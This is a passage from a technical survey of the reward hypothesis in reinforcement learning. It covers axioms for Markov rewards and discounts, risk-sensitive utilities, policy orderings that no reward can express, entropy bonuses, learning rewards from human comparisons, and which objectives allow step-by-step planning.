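U(*s*, *a*Π) = R(*s*, *a*) + Γ(*s*, *a*) E[U(*s*′, Π)],

where *s*′ is the next state and Γ is positive.

The proof relies on the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For a fixed state and action, we can measure the utility of each later plan either before the action or after it. Dynamic consistency implies that these two expected-utility scales rank all the plans the same way, including randomised ones, so they can differ only in their zero and unit. R is the change of zero and Γ is the change of unit. Γ need not be the same for every action. For instance, a courier who discounts by calendar time should discount more heavily after a step that takes a week than after one that takes a day.

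Γ can exceed 1, in which case an action makes later results matter more. Meyer and Epstein had derived the same formula with Γ capped at 1, arguing that utility would otherwise grow without bound if the agent repeated such an action forever. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as White cannot play e4 on every move of a chess game, and that an agent needs no preferences about impossible histories. Later results need only be discounted in the long run.

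Even so, a fixed discount is enough to find an optimal policy. Pitis proves that, for any discount factor below 1, exactly one reward gives the right optimal utility for every state and action. But that reward may rank the other policies wrongly, as in the cliff example.

Pitis's proof applies independence to the agent's own randomising as well as to chance in the environment. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restricts the axiom to the environment. This allows for agents that get an "entropy bonus", an extra reward for making their actions less predictable. Such an agent may strictly prefer tossing a coin to choose between two equally good actions over simply taking either one, which unrestricted independence forbids. With the restriction, however, the axioms imply Pitis's formula only for deterministic plans, and extending it to randomised ones takes another assumption.

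### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, obtain the same kind of formula by adding a single axiom to the usual four. They rank lotteries of finite trajectories, which are easier to describe than prospects. Their axiom, *memorylessness*, requires that if the agent prefers one future to another, it also prefers it when the same past comes before both. Write *t*·*h* for the history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h*. By the same argument about changes of scale,

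*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*h*), with *m*(*t*) above 0.

We now need only two numbers for each possible step, instead of one for each history.

Memorylessness prevents the past from changing how the agent ranks its possible futures, but the past can still change how much the choice between them matters. Suppose step A has a reward of 1 and multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.1, while step B has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. Either step can lead to an ending worth 5 or one worth 4. A is better than B on its own, and the ending worth 5 is better after either step. But A with the better ending is worth 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, while B with the worse ending is worth 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

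If *m*(*t*) is 1 for every step, utility is a plain sum of rewards and this cannot happen. The axiom that guarantees it is *additivity*. Let L and M be two lotteries over what happens next, and let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be two histories that end in the same state. For any lotteries N and K and any probability *p*,

*p*(*h*₁·L) + (1 − *p*)N ≽ *p*(*h*₁·M) + (1 − *p*)K

must hold exactly when it holds with *h*₂ in place of *h*₁. N and K act as weights on a balance: they measure how much better L is than M, and the answer must be the same after either history. A plain sum can still imitate a constant discount. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of the process ending after each step.

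Some goals satisfy a still stronger condition, *path-obliviousness*, under which only the first and last states of a trajectory matter. The utility of a trajectory is then a number assigned to its last state minus a number assigned to its first. The goals of chess and freestyle swimming are path-oblivious, but those of gymnastics and diving are not.

| Added to the four axioms | Utility of a history |
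|---|---|
| Nothing | Any number |
| Memorylessness | *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(*h*), with *m*(*t*) > 0 |
| Additivity | *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *u*(*h*) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) |

### Temporal indifference

Bowling and colleagues base their fifth axiom on the observation that preferences over lotteries can express the relative size of differences in utility. If A is better than B by as much as C is better than D, then *u*(A) − *u*(B) = *u*(C) − *u*(D). Rearranging gives *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C), so an even chance of A or D is exactly as good as an even chance of B or C. Lotteries with unequal chances can likewise express that one difference is γ times another.

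*Temporal γ-indifference* requires that, for every step *t* and all lotteries of histories A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(*t*))] (*t*·A) + [γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(*t*))] (*t*·B) + [γ(*t*)/(1 + γ(*t*))] A,

where γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1. In other words, putting *t* first multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(*t*).

The axiom is easiest to understand when the discount is 1, because both fractions are then ½. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you go on holiday or into hospital, and one of the two must be delayed by a day. The axiom requires you to be indifferent about which one is delayed, however much you prefer the holiday. An impatient person would rather delay the hospital than the holiday, and so has a discount below 1. If their discount is ½, they are indifferent between a gamble with a two-thirds chance of a delayed holiday and a one-third chance of immediate hospital,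 and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of delayed hospital and a one-third chance of an immediate holiday.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of a utility function with *u*(empty history) = 0 and

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

To derive the formula, let A be the history *h* and B the empty history. Taking expected utilities on both sides of the axiom and multiplying by 1 + γ(*t*) gives *u*(*t*·*h*) = *u*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*), where we can call *u*(*t*) the reward *r*(*t*). Conversely, the formula implies that *u*(*t*·A) − γ(*t*)*u*(A) and *u*(*t*·B) − γ(*t*)*u*(B) both equal *r*(*t*). Setting them equal and rearranging gives the axiom.

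For a history of three steps, the utility is

*r*(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)*r*(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)*r*(*t*₃).

A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 gives a plain sum of rewards, and a discount of 0 ends an episode. The preferences determine the discount, so the designer cannot choose it for convenience.

When discount factors are positive, temporal indifference is memorylessness with each discount factor capped at 1. This cap excludes some reasonable preferences. In backgammon, a player can offer to double the stakes, and if the opponent accepts, everything that follows counts twice. If later observations do not show that the stakes have doubled, only a discount factor of 2 on the doubling step can represent this. Pitis's framework and memorylessness both allow such a factor.

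### What the theorem means for the reward hypothesis

Under Bowling and colleagues' definitions, a Markov reward can represent exactly the goals that satisfy the five axioms. They say this result neither affirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. But the hypothesis covers all goals, so one genuine goal that violates an axiom would refute it.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that no Markov reward can express three natural kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that call for aversion to risk, and "modal" tasks, which also depend on what the agent could have done. Nobody disputes the theorem, so most of the disagreement is about whether such tasks count as goals and which rewards and discounts to allow. The paper's claim is too strong for tasks that call for aversion to risk.

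### Exponential utility as a reward with a varying discount

Suppose an agent cares about the undiscounted total G of some original rewards, such as money, and has the risk-averse utility

*u* = 1 − exp(−αG), with α above 0.

If a step *t* pays *r* and the rest of the history pays G(*h*), then

*u*(*t*·*h*) = 1 − exp(−α*r*) exp(−αG(*h*)) = [1 − exp(−α*r*)] + exp(−α*r*)*u*(*h*).

This has the form the theorem requires, with new reward 1 − exp(−α*r*) and discount exp(−α*r*). If *r* is never negative, the discount lies between 0 and 1, so the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

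Take α = 0.1 and the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. Their utilities are 0.393 and 0.334. If the agent has just earned 5, the new reward for that step is 0.393 and the discount is 0.607. The sure 5 then brings the total utility to 0.393 + 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.632, and the gamble brings it to 0.596. The gap has narrowed from 0.060 to 0.036, but the agent still prefers the sure 5.

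We can picture each step as a draw that the agent wins with probability 1 − exp(−α*r*), where *r* is the payment at that step. The chance of winning at least once is then 1 − exp(−αG), so the risk-averse agent acts as though it were trying to win at least one draw. A large payment increases the discount on later draws because the agent has probably already won, not because it is impatient.

With negative payments, the discount exceeds 1. Losing 5 gives a discount of exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, which memorylessness allows but temporal indifference does not. If every history has the same number of steps, we can avoid this by adding a constant to each payment, which leaves an exponential agent's preferences unchanged. If the number of steps can vary without limit, expected utilities may not be finite. In an example from Liu and Koenig, an agent pays for each attempt to reach a goal, and each attempt succeeds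 with probability 1/2. Its utility is exponential, with each unit of cost doubling the loss. The expected utility is minus infinity whether an attempt costs 1 or 2, so it does not rank the cheaper attempts higher.

The result is consistent with a theorem of Skalse and Abate, though the two seem to conflict. They prove that, except in trivial cases, no Markov reward represents an increasing function of the return unless the function only rescales it. But they assume a discounted return and require the new reward to use the same fixed discount factor, while the derivation for exponential utility needs an undiscounted total and a discount that varies with the payment.

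Marthe and colleagues confirm that exponential utility loses its step-by-step structure if the original rewards are discounted. Discounting shrinks later payments, and an exponential agent is less cautious when the stakes are smaller. With α = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the agent prefers the sure 5 to the gamble on 11 when the payment is immediate. If both options pay two steps later, their payments are worth a quarter as much, and the agent prefers the gamble, with an expected utility of 0.120 against 0.118. The agent violates memorylessness because the delay alone reverses its preference.

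### Why other concave utilities fail

The earlier square-root agent satisfies independence over histories, but it switches from the sure 5 to the gamble when a step that yields 1,000 comes before both options. No Markov reward can represent this reversal, even if the discount can take any positive value.

The same is true of every other smooth concave utility of the total, if payments can be of any size. Memorylessness would require, for a payment *x* followed by a payment *y*, that

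*u*(*x* + *y*) = *r*(*x*) + *m*(*x*)*u*(*y*).

Differentiating once and twice with respect to *y* gives *u*′(*x* + *y*) = *m*(*x*)*u*′(*y*) and *u*″(*x* + *y*) = *m*(*x*)*u*″(*y*). Dividing the second equation by the first removes *m*(*x*), so absolute risk aversion, −*u*″/*u*′, is the same at *x* + *y* as at *y*. Only linear and exponential functions have this property, which rules out square-root, logarithmic and quadratic utility.

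*Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022) describes a classification of utilities by how many times a change in wealth can switch the agent's preference between two options. Linear and exponential utilities allow no switches. *One-switch* utilities, which include some sums of a linear and an exponential function, allow at most one switch for each pair of options. For example, an agent with *u*(*x*) = *x* − 10exp(−0.1*x*) takes the sure 5 if it has earned less than about 1.81, and the gamble if it has earned more. Even one switch violates memorylessness, although it is reasonable for someone to take more risks as they get richer.

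The designer can fix this by including the total earned so far in the latest observation. The reward for a step can then be √(new total) − √(old total), and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. This is the trivial reward again, but it requires remembering only one number, and the same method works for any utility of the total. Whether a Markov reward can express this kind of caution therefore depends on what the designer includes in the current state.

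### Incomparable values and human choices

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) warn in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, whether or not this is appropriate. Their main example is the completeness axiom. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they point out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only heavier or longer. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way, as may a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

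Incomparable values are a good objection to the claim that rewards can express every goal. If a designer has no view on how to trade happiness against justice, any reward will still impose a trade-off between them. The example of the walk and the breakfast is less convincing, because people choose between such things easily, and completeness requires only a ranking. A common unit of value requires the other axioms as well. *Three Dogmas* also goes too far in saying that independence rejects risk-sensitive objectives because of the Allais paradox. Independence rules out the Allais choices and CVaR, but an agent with exponential utility is risk-averse, satisfies independence, and can have a Markov reward.

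Another objection is that people violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it, so irrational behaviour does not show that the goal is irrational. This reply covers mistakes, such as careless clicks in an experiment, but not people who keep their Allais choices after hearing the arguments against them, or the participants in Herweg and colleagues' experiment who deliberately rejected an axiom. For them, the violation is part of what they want. They would deny the theorem's assumption that all goals can be expressed rationally.

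*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that evolution involves a different kind of goal-directed behaviour. On this account, a bacterium's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to replicate, and it regulates its temperature or acidity to that end. A reward of 1 for replicating would express this goal, so the example is not a good counterexample by itself. The argument has to rest on evolution being open-ended, with no objective fixed in advance.

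### Rewards as a language for goals

Even if a suitable reward exists, it may be hard to find or to use. Bowling and colleagues describe an algorithm that constructs the reward and discount from preferences. It sorts all the possible steps, along with the histories in which one step is done twice, and measures the utility of each by finding an equally good lottery between the best and the worst. The utility of a single step is its reward. The utility of doing the step twice is *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*r*(*t*), which gives the discount unless the reward is zero. A computer can sort quickly, but someone has to supply the preferences. With 100 observations and 10 actions, there are 1,000 possible steps and about 2,000 histories to compare, many of which the person may never have thought about.

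In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to language, treating rewards as the syntax and preferences over policies as the meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different rewards can have the same meaning, as active and passive versions of a sentence do. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours, for example, might also reward themselves for beating the previous day's time. If nothing penalises slower days, the best strategy is to keep slowing down and improving again. If slower days carry a matching penalty, the extra rewards become differences between the numbers attached to two states, which cancel over any cycle and leave the optimal behaviour unchanged.

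Results about which preferences a reward can express do not show how quickly an agent can learn from the reward, or how easily we can combine it with another. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that knows the best route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and the best route to the large cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may go straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before it plans a route.

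Abel and Ho also point out that the theorem depends on how we connect rewards to preferences. Bowling and colleagues compare policies by what happens eventually, but this is one of several possible rules, and another could make different preferences expressible. Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals tied to experience will reduce to some preference relation. Two years earlier, *Three Dogmas* had called preferences "just another language" for goals. If that is right, we can use the five axioms to determine when preferences can be translated into rewards, but not whether those preferences captured the goal.

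## Policy orderings that no reward function expresses

The five axioms determine which preferences over histories a Markov reward can represent, but they are awkward to check for a particular task. A designer usually has a fixed environment and some idea of which policies are better. Geometry then gives a more direct test of whether a reward can produce that ranking.

### Expected return as a count of visits

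A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

m(*s*, *a*) = Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in *s* and takes *a* at step *t*).

The expected return is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action. The table shows this calculation for the earlier courier, who either takes the road or takes the ferry and tosses a coin at the harbour.

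| State and action | Reward | Visits by road | Visits by ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, road | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Depot, ferry | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Town, deliver | 10 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Harbour, sell | 5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Harbour, go home | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expected return | | 6 | 6.65 |

Each list of visits is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair. Expected return is a linear function on this space, so policies with the same return lie on a flat slice, and the slices for different returns are parallel. Changing the reward can turn the slices, but it can't bend them or make them cross. They correspond to the straight, parallel indifference lines in the probability triangle. If the equally good policies in an ordering form curved slices, or slices that would cross if extended, no Markov reward expresses that ordering.

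Policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches occupy the same point, so no reward can separate them. Abel and colleagues give an example with two such policies.

A policy's visits contain less information than its lottery over trajectories. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow, its visits are the average of theirs. Two such mixtures can produce quite different trajectories and still have the same visits. Any Markov reward then gives both mixtures the same expected return, even though a utility over trajectories can rank one above the other.

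### Acting differently in two states

This explains why no reward function expresses the earlier task in which an agent must use different actions in two alternating states, X and Y. The policy *ab* takes *a* in X and *b* in Y. The policies *ab* and *ba* should rank above *aa* and *bb*.

Let *x* be the probability of taking *b* in X, and *y* the probability of taking *b* in Y. The visits depend only on these two numbers, so the policies fill a square, with *ab* and *ba* at opposite corners and *aa* and *bb* at the other two. Whatever the reward, the expected return has the form J = *c* + *gx* + *hy*. Adding the returns at opposite corners gives

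J(*ab*) + J(*ba*) = 2*c* + *g* + *h* = J(*aa*) + J(*bb*).

But if *ab* and *ba* each beat both of the others, the left side must be larger than the right. The diagonals of the square cross at its centre, so choosing between *ab* and *ba* by coin toss gives the same expected visits as choosing between *aa* and *bb* that way, even though the actions always alternate in the first case and never in the second.

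The equation also implies that if *aa*, *ab* and *ba* are equally good, *bb* must be just as good. A designer who wants to exclude only *bb* can still rank it last by letting the other three differ, for example by rewarding *a* slightly more than *b* in both states.

Abel and colleagues show that the conflict over *ab* and *ba* arises for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. They also prove that if a reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, then any two acceptable deterministic policies are linked by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the last in one state. This is because we can turn any acceptable deterministic policy into a given optimal policy by changing the action in one state at a time without the value ever falling, so every policy along the way is also acceptable. The policies *ab* and *ba* differ in both states, and both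 policies between them are unacceptable. The task of always moving in the same direction on a grid fails for the same reason, because "always left" and "always up" differ in every square.

Linear programming can find a suitable reward or show that none exists, because each required comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues applied this method to randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to one contrived example, but the results are weak evidence about how often they matter, because people's tasks are not random sets of policies.

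Several rewards together can express preferences that a single reward cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies can be characterised by a multidimensional reward. A policy counts as acceptable if its expected return is high enough in every dimension. For the two-state task, we could require the agent to use *a* at least half of the time and *b* at least half of the time. Among the deterministic policies, only *ab* and *ba* meet both requirements. But an agent that chooses its action by coin toss at every step also meets them, so they still do not capture the wish for alternating actions.

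### Memory and the penalty on variance

Bowling and colleagues attribute the two-state failure to their fifth axiom, temporal indifference. This seems right, since letting the reward depend on the previous action fixes the failure. They give the same diagnosis for an agent that maximises its mean return minus *k* times the variance. The earlier discussion of risk attitudes showed that such an agent violates independence.

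In their example, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. Suppose the two random results are equally likely. The table gives the scores for *k* = 4.

| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Same as the first result | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
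| Opposite of the first result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Choosing the opposite scores 1 and always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − *k*/4, so choosing the opposite is best when *k* is above 2. If the state at the second step does not include the first result, no Markov reward can make this policy better than every policy that ignores the result. If it does, a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite and 0 otherwise makes the policy optimal. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the problem is a violation of the fifth axiom, which adding information to the state can overcome.

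That conclusion holds only for the best policy. Consider agents that always choose 1 after a 0, and choose 1 with probability *q* after a 1. Their total is 2 with probability *q*/2 and otherwise 1. With *k* = 4, the score is 0.5 when *q* is ½ or 1, but only 0.4375 when *q* is ¾. Expected return is linear in *q*, even if the reward depends on the full history. A reward that gives *q* = ½ and *q* = 1 the same expected return must therefore give every *q* between them that return too, so it cannot rank ¾ lower. Remembering more adds dimensions to the space of visits, which can separate policies that used to coincide, but the variance penalty keeps the sets of equally scored policies curved however much is remembered.

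So this ordering violates independence as well as the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues define the reward hypothesis as requiring the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the goal. Their remedy fails by that standard, but it is good for a designer who only needs the optimal policy.

### A constraint on the average

Another common objective is to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that such objectives can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a courier wants the highest average pay, provided parcels are not late on average, and ranks every plan that meets this condition above every plan that does not.

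| Route | Pay | Hours early |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | 5 | 0 |
| Late | 10 | −1 |
| Early | 2 | 3 |

The courier prefers the punctual route to the late one because the late route breaks the condition. If each is mixed evenly with the early route, the punctual mixture pays 3.5 on average and the late mixture pays 6. Both mixtures arrive early on average and so meet the condition, and the courier prefers the late mixture because it pays more. This reversal violates independence.

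Continuity fails because the early route ranks between the punctual and late routes, yet no mixture of those two is exactly as good as the early route. Any chance of taking the late route, however small, makes the mixture late on average and so worse than the early route. Without that chance, the mixture is just the punctual route, which is better than the early one.

The best plan is to take the late route three quarters of the time and the early route otherwise, which on average pays 8 and arrives on time. A reward equal to pay plus 2 for each hour early makes this plan optimal, but it gives the same 8 to a courier who is always late. An agent trained on that reward would have no reason to arrive on time on average.

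### Combining several rewards into one

Constraints are one of many ways to combine rewards. Skalse and Abate consider objectives that rank policies using only their expected returns under several rewards. They prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. In that case, if there are two original rewards and each policy is plotted by its two expected returns, equally good policies lie on parallel straight lines. The result resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. However, Harsanyi assumed preferences over every possible lottery, while an environment offers only some.

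| Objective | How it ranks policies | What a weighted sum cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | By the first expected return, with the second breaking ties | Any loss on the first outweighs every gain on the second |
| Worst case | By the lowest expected return | A mixture can be better than both policies in it |
| Targets | By how many expected returns reach their targets | The ranking jumps at each target and is level elsewhere |
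| Constraint | By the second expected return, once the first reaches its target | Raising the first matters a great deal below the target and not at all above it |

For example, if one policy has expected returns of 4 and 0 and another has 0 and 4, an even mixture of them has 2 and 2. Under the worst-case objective, each policy scores 0 and the mixture scores 2, but any weighted sum that gives the two policies equal scores also gives the mixture that score.

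Skalse and Abate find that a single reward can express these objectives only in degenerate cases, such as when one reward always gives the lowest return. But their theorem concerns complete rankings of policies. The achievable combinations of expected returns form a convex region, so if none of a policy's returns can be raised without lowering another, some weighted sum of the rewards makes that policy optimal, though perhaps tied with others. Adjusting the weights is therefore a reasonable way to search for a good compromise, even when no weighted sum ranks every policy as the designer would.

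### When the order of trajectories fixes the attitude to risk

The earlier theorem of Skalse and Abate about increasing functions of the return needs only an assumption about how rewards order trajectories. Suppose two Markov rewards have the same discount factor, which is at least 0.5, and put all trajectories in the same order. The two returns must then satisfy

G₁ = *b*G₂ + *a*, with *b* above 0.

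This excludes all the standard concave utilities of the discounted return, including exponential, isoelastic, logarithmic and quadratic ones. The earlier reward for exponential utility is not a counterexample, because its discount varies.

The theorem's assumption covers only trajectories that are certain, but its conclusion also determines how the agent ranks gambles. This is possible because trade-offs between steps, such as how much the agent would give up now for a given amount later, reveal how far apart the rewards are as well as their order, just as trade-offs between probabilities do.

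Skalse and Abate do not know whether the condition on the discount factor is necessary, but an example shows that it can't be dropped altogether. With one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0.1, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 order all trajectories the same way as rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1, because later steps can never make up for the first difference between two trajectories. Yet the two returns are not rescaled versions of each other. In practice this hardly matters, since designers typically use discount factors of at least 0.9.

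A more important limitation is that the theorem counts every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the environment. If the environment is a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, the whole past can be read from the current state, and a reward function can express any function of the return. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour elsewhere. That is a fair objection to relying on the tree, but not to storing the return so far and the time in the state, which works without detailed knowledge of the environment.

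Dependence on the environment is harder to avoid in tasks about what the agent could do. One example is the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to where it started. In a known building, a designer can list the rooms with no way back and penalise entering them, but if someone locks a door, the list changes. Skalse and Abate prove that for each environment some ordinary reward matches such an instruction, but a single reward can match it in all environments only if the instruction doesn't really depend on what is possible. An agent trained in an imperfect simulation might need this kind of instruction.

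### Seventeen ways to state an objective

A designer who finds a Markov reward too restrictive can specify the objective another way. Subramani and colleagues compared all 289 ordered pairs of the seventeen alternatives mentioned earlier, asking whether one can express every policy ordering that the other can in every finite environment. Often, neither can express all the orderings that the other can. Each of the five in the table can express an ordering that none of the other four can.

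| Objective | Score of a policy | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected return, with a reward that can use a finite memory | The score cannot jump when the policy changes slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a trajectory satisfies a logical formula | It cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | It ignores differences that disappear after finitely many steps |
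| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected return | It ties policies with the same expected return |
| Regularised reward | Expected return adjusted by a function of the action probabilities in each state | It cannot use what happened earlier |

Suppose an agent must never press a button. A logical formula for this rule gives a score of 1 to an agent that never presses the button and 0 to one that presses it with probability 0.001 at every step, because the second agent will almost certainly press it eventually. With discounted rewards, even a reward machine must give the two agents almost equal scores if that probability is small enough.

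Applying a function to each trajectory's return before averaging gives an expected utility. Applying a function to the average return instead can express the earlier ordering with a threshold at one half, which no expected utility can. Another kind of objective applies any function to the expected returns of many rewards. Subramani and colleagues show that such objectives can express any numerical score that depends only on the lottery over trajectories, but may need one reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would be 100,000 rewards in an environment with 100 states and 10 actions.

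Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive objectives in general, but they did not study how expressiveness trades off against ease of optimisation. Their comparison also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. It is therefore more useful for ruling out an objective than for choosing one. For example, a designer who needs a strict threshold can see that no reward machine can express it, but not whether an agent can learn from an objective that does.

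### Rewards for randomness

The entropy bonus, a form of regularised reward, is probably the most widely used objective that violates independence. It adds H(π)/β to the value of each choice, where H(π) = −Σ π(*a*) log π(*a*) measures how unpredictable the action is. With β = 1 and two actions worth 5 each, tossing a fair coin between them is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than always taking the same one. The bonus is curved in the probabilities, so the sets of equally good policies are curved too.

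The best policy under this objective is the *softmax* policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × its value). With independence restricted to chance in the environment, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* derives both the policy and the bonus from further axioms. One axiom requires the ratio between the probabilities of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values, whatever else is available. If ψ(*d*) is the ratio for a difference of *d*, then with three actions

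ψ(*d*₁)ψ(*d*₂) = ψ(*d*₁ + *d*₂).

Better actions must be more likely, so ψ must be a rising exponential, which gives softmax. Another axiom requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose without that action. This axiom yields the entropy bonus when combined with the requirement that improving an option never lowers the value of a choice.

Without the bonus, an extra option can make a softmax agent worse off. Suppose β = 1 and an agent has one action, worth 5. If it gains a second action worth 4, it will take the better one 73% of the time and earn 4.73 on average. With the bonus, the choice between the two is worth log(e⁵ + e⁴) ≈ 5.31.

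An agent could also avoid the loss by always taking the better action, so the argument depends on whether choosing is valuable in itself. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* interprets the bonus as the value of remaining able to change course. This makes sense for an agent that is still learning but is much less convincing when the values are known and fixed. The paper also assumes that choice has value rather than deriving this from the axioms.

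Softmax also gives too much combined probability to near-duplicate actions. If a language model has eleven equally good answers and ten are paraphrases of one another, the paraphrases together get a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Grouping similar actions and choosing between the groups first can correct this, but someone has to decide which actions are similar.

### Learning a reward from people's preferences

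These limits also apply to methods that infer a reward from human judgements. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips by learning a reward from people's comparisons of its behaviour. Skalse and Abate point out that most such methods fit a single Markov reward, and so assume that such a reward can represent what people want.

In the two-state task, suppose someone always prefers trajectories from the alternating policies, *ab* and *ba*, to trajectories from *aa* and *bb*. The usual statistical model makes the probability of preferring one trajectory to another a logistic function of the difference in their returns. Raising the reward for *b* in Y raises the predicted probability of preferring *ab* to *aa*, but lowers that of preferring *ba* to *bb* by the same amount. If all four comparisons are equally common, the best-fitting reward treats both actions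 alike and gives each answer a probability of one half, even though the person always answers the same way. If the comparison of *ab* with *aa* is more common than the others, the fitted reward favours *b* in Y, a preference the person doesn't have.

Fitting a reward to whole trajectories avoids this, and developers of language models often do something similar by scoring complete responses. But Wanqiao Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that a reward model can systematically misrank responses when one category contains many near-duplicates, if its model of comparisons is based on the assumption that irrelevant alternatives don't matter. Developers then typically train the language model to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. Like the entropy bonus, this penalty is nonlinear in the probabilities, so the final objective is not an expected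 reward even if the learned reward is perfect.

Comparing single trajectories also does not reveal preferences about lotteries. Someone who wants low variance, or a fair chance for each of two patients, may have no view about which of two particular results is better. Their answers would still fit some utility function over trajectories, and training would then maximise its average without anyone having asked whether they wanted that. Asking people to compare policies by their full distributions of results could reveal such preferences, but training an agent to follow them would require an objective other than expected reward.

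## Which risk-sensitive objectives can be optimised step by step

An agent with a risk-sensitive objective still has to find a policy that does well on it. It can't try every policy, because even with 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to pick an action for every state and step. If the objective is the average total reward, the agent can instead work backwards from the last step. Very few risk-sensitive objectives allow this method without extra memory.

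### Working backwards

*Dynamic programming* starts by finding the best action in each state at the last step. It then works back to the start one step at a time, finding the best action in each state assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards. Suppose the earlier courier does not discount. At the harbour, selling the parcel for 5 beats going home with nothing, and in the town the courier delivers for 10. The ferry is worth −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 on average, and the road is worth −3 + 10 = 7.

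In general, the value of taking action *a* in state *s* at step *h* is

Q_h(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*] + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max Q_{h+1}(*s*′, *a*′),

where the sum is over next states *s*′ and the maximum is over the next actions *a*′. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the planner calculates only 1,000 such values.

The planner saves work by discarding plans early. Once it has found that selling is better than going home from the harbour, it discards every plan in which the courier goes home from there. This is safe only if nothing outside the harbour could make going home the better choice.

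Step-by-step optimisation also requires independence, meaning that the best choice in one branch must not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose the agent in the earlier coin toss maximises CVaR, the average over its worst half of results. Heads gives it 10, and tails lets it choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 10. A backward planner considers that choice alone and takes the sure 1, because the gamble's worst half averages 0. Over the whole coin toss, however, the plan to take the sure 1 has a CVaR of 1, while the plan to gamble has a CVaR of 5.

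Reward already collected must not affect the agent's preferences either. Marthe and colleagues call this the *translation property*, meaning that adding the same amount to every result never reverses a preference. The earlier agent with square-root utility violates it, because it switches from the sure 5 to the gamble on 11 once it has collected 1,000. A backward planner chooses the sure 5 even when the previous step always gives 1,000.

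An objective can have either failure without the other. CVaR still has the translation property, because adding 1,000 to every result adds 1,000 to CVaR. Square-root utility still satisfies independence.

### Why only the mean and exponential utility qualify

Marthe and colleagues prove that, without discounting, the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous objectives for which backward planning always finds the best policy. "Continuous" means that a small change in the distribution of the return changes the score only slightly. Objectives that rank policies in the same order count as the same. The proof has three steps:

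1. For any objective that lacks independence or the translation property, there is a two-step problem, like the two above, in which backward planning fails. So the objective must have both properties.
2. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous objective that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expected value of some function *f* of the return.
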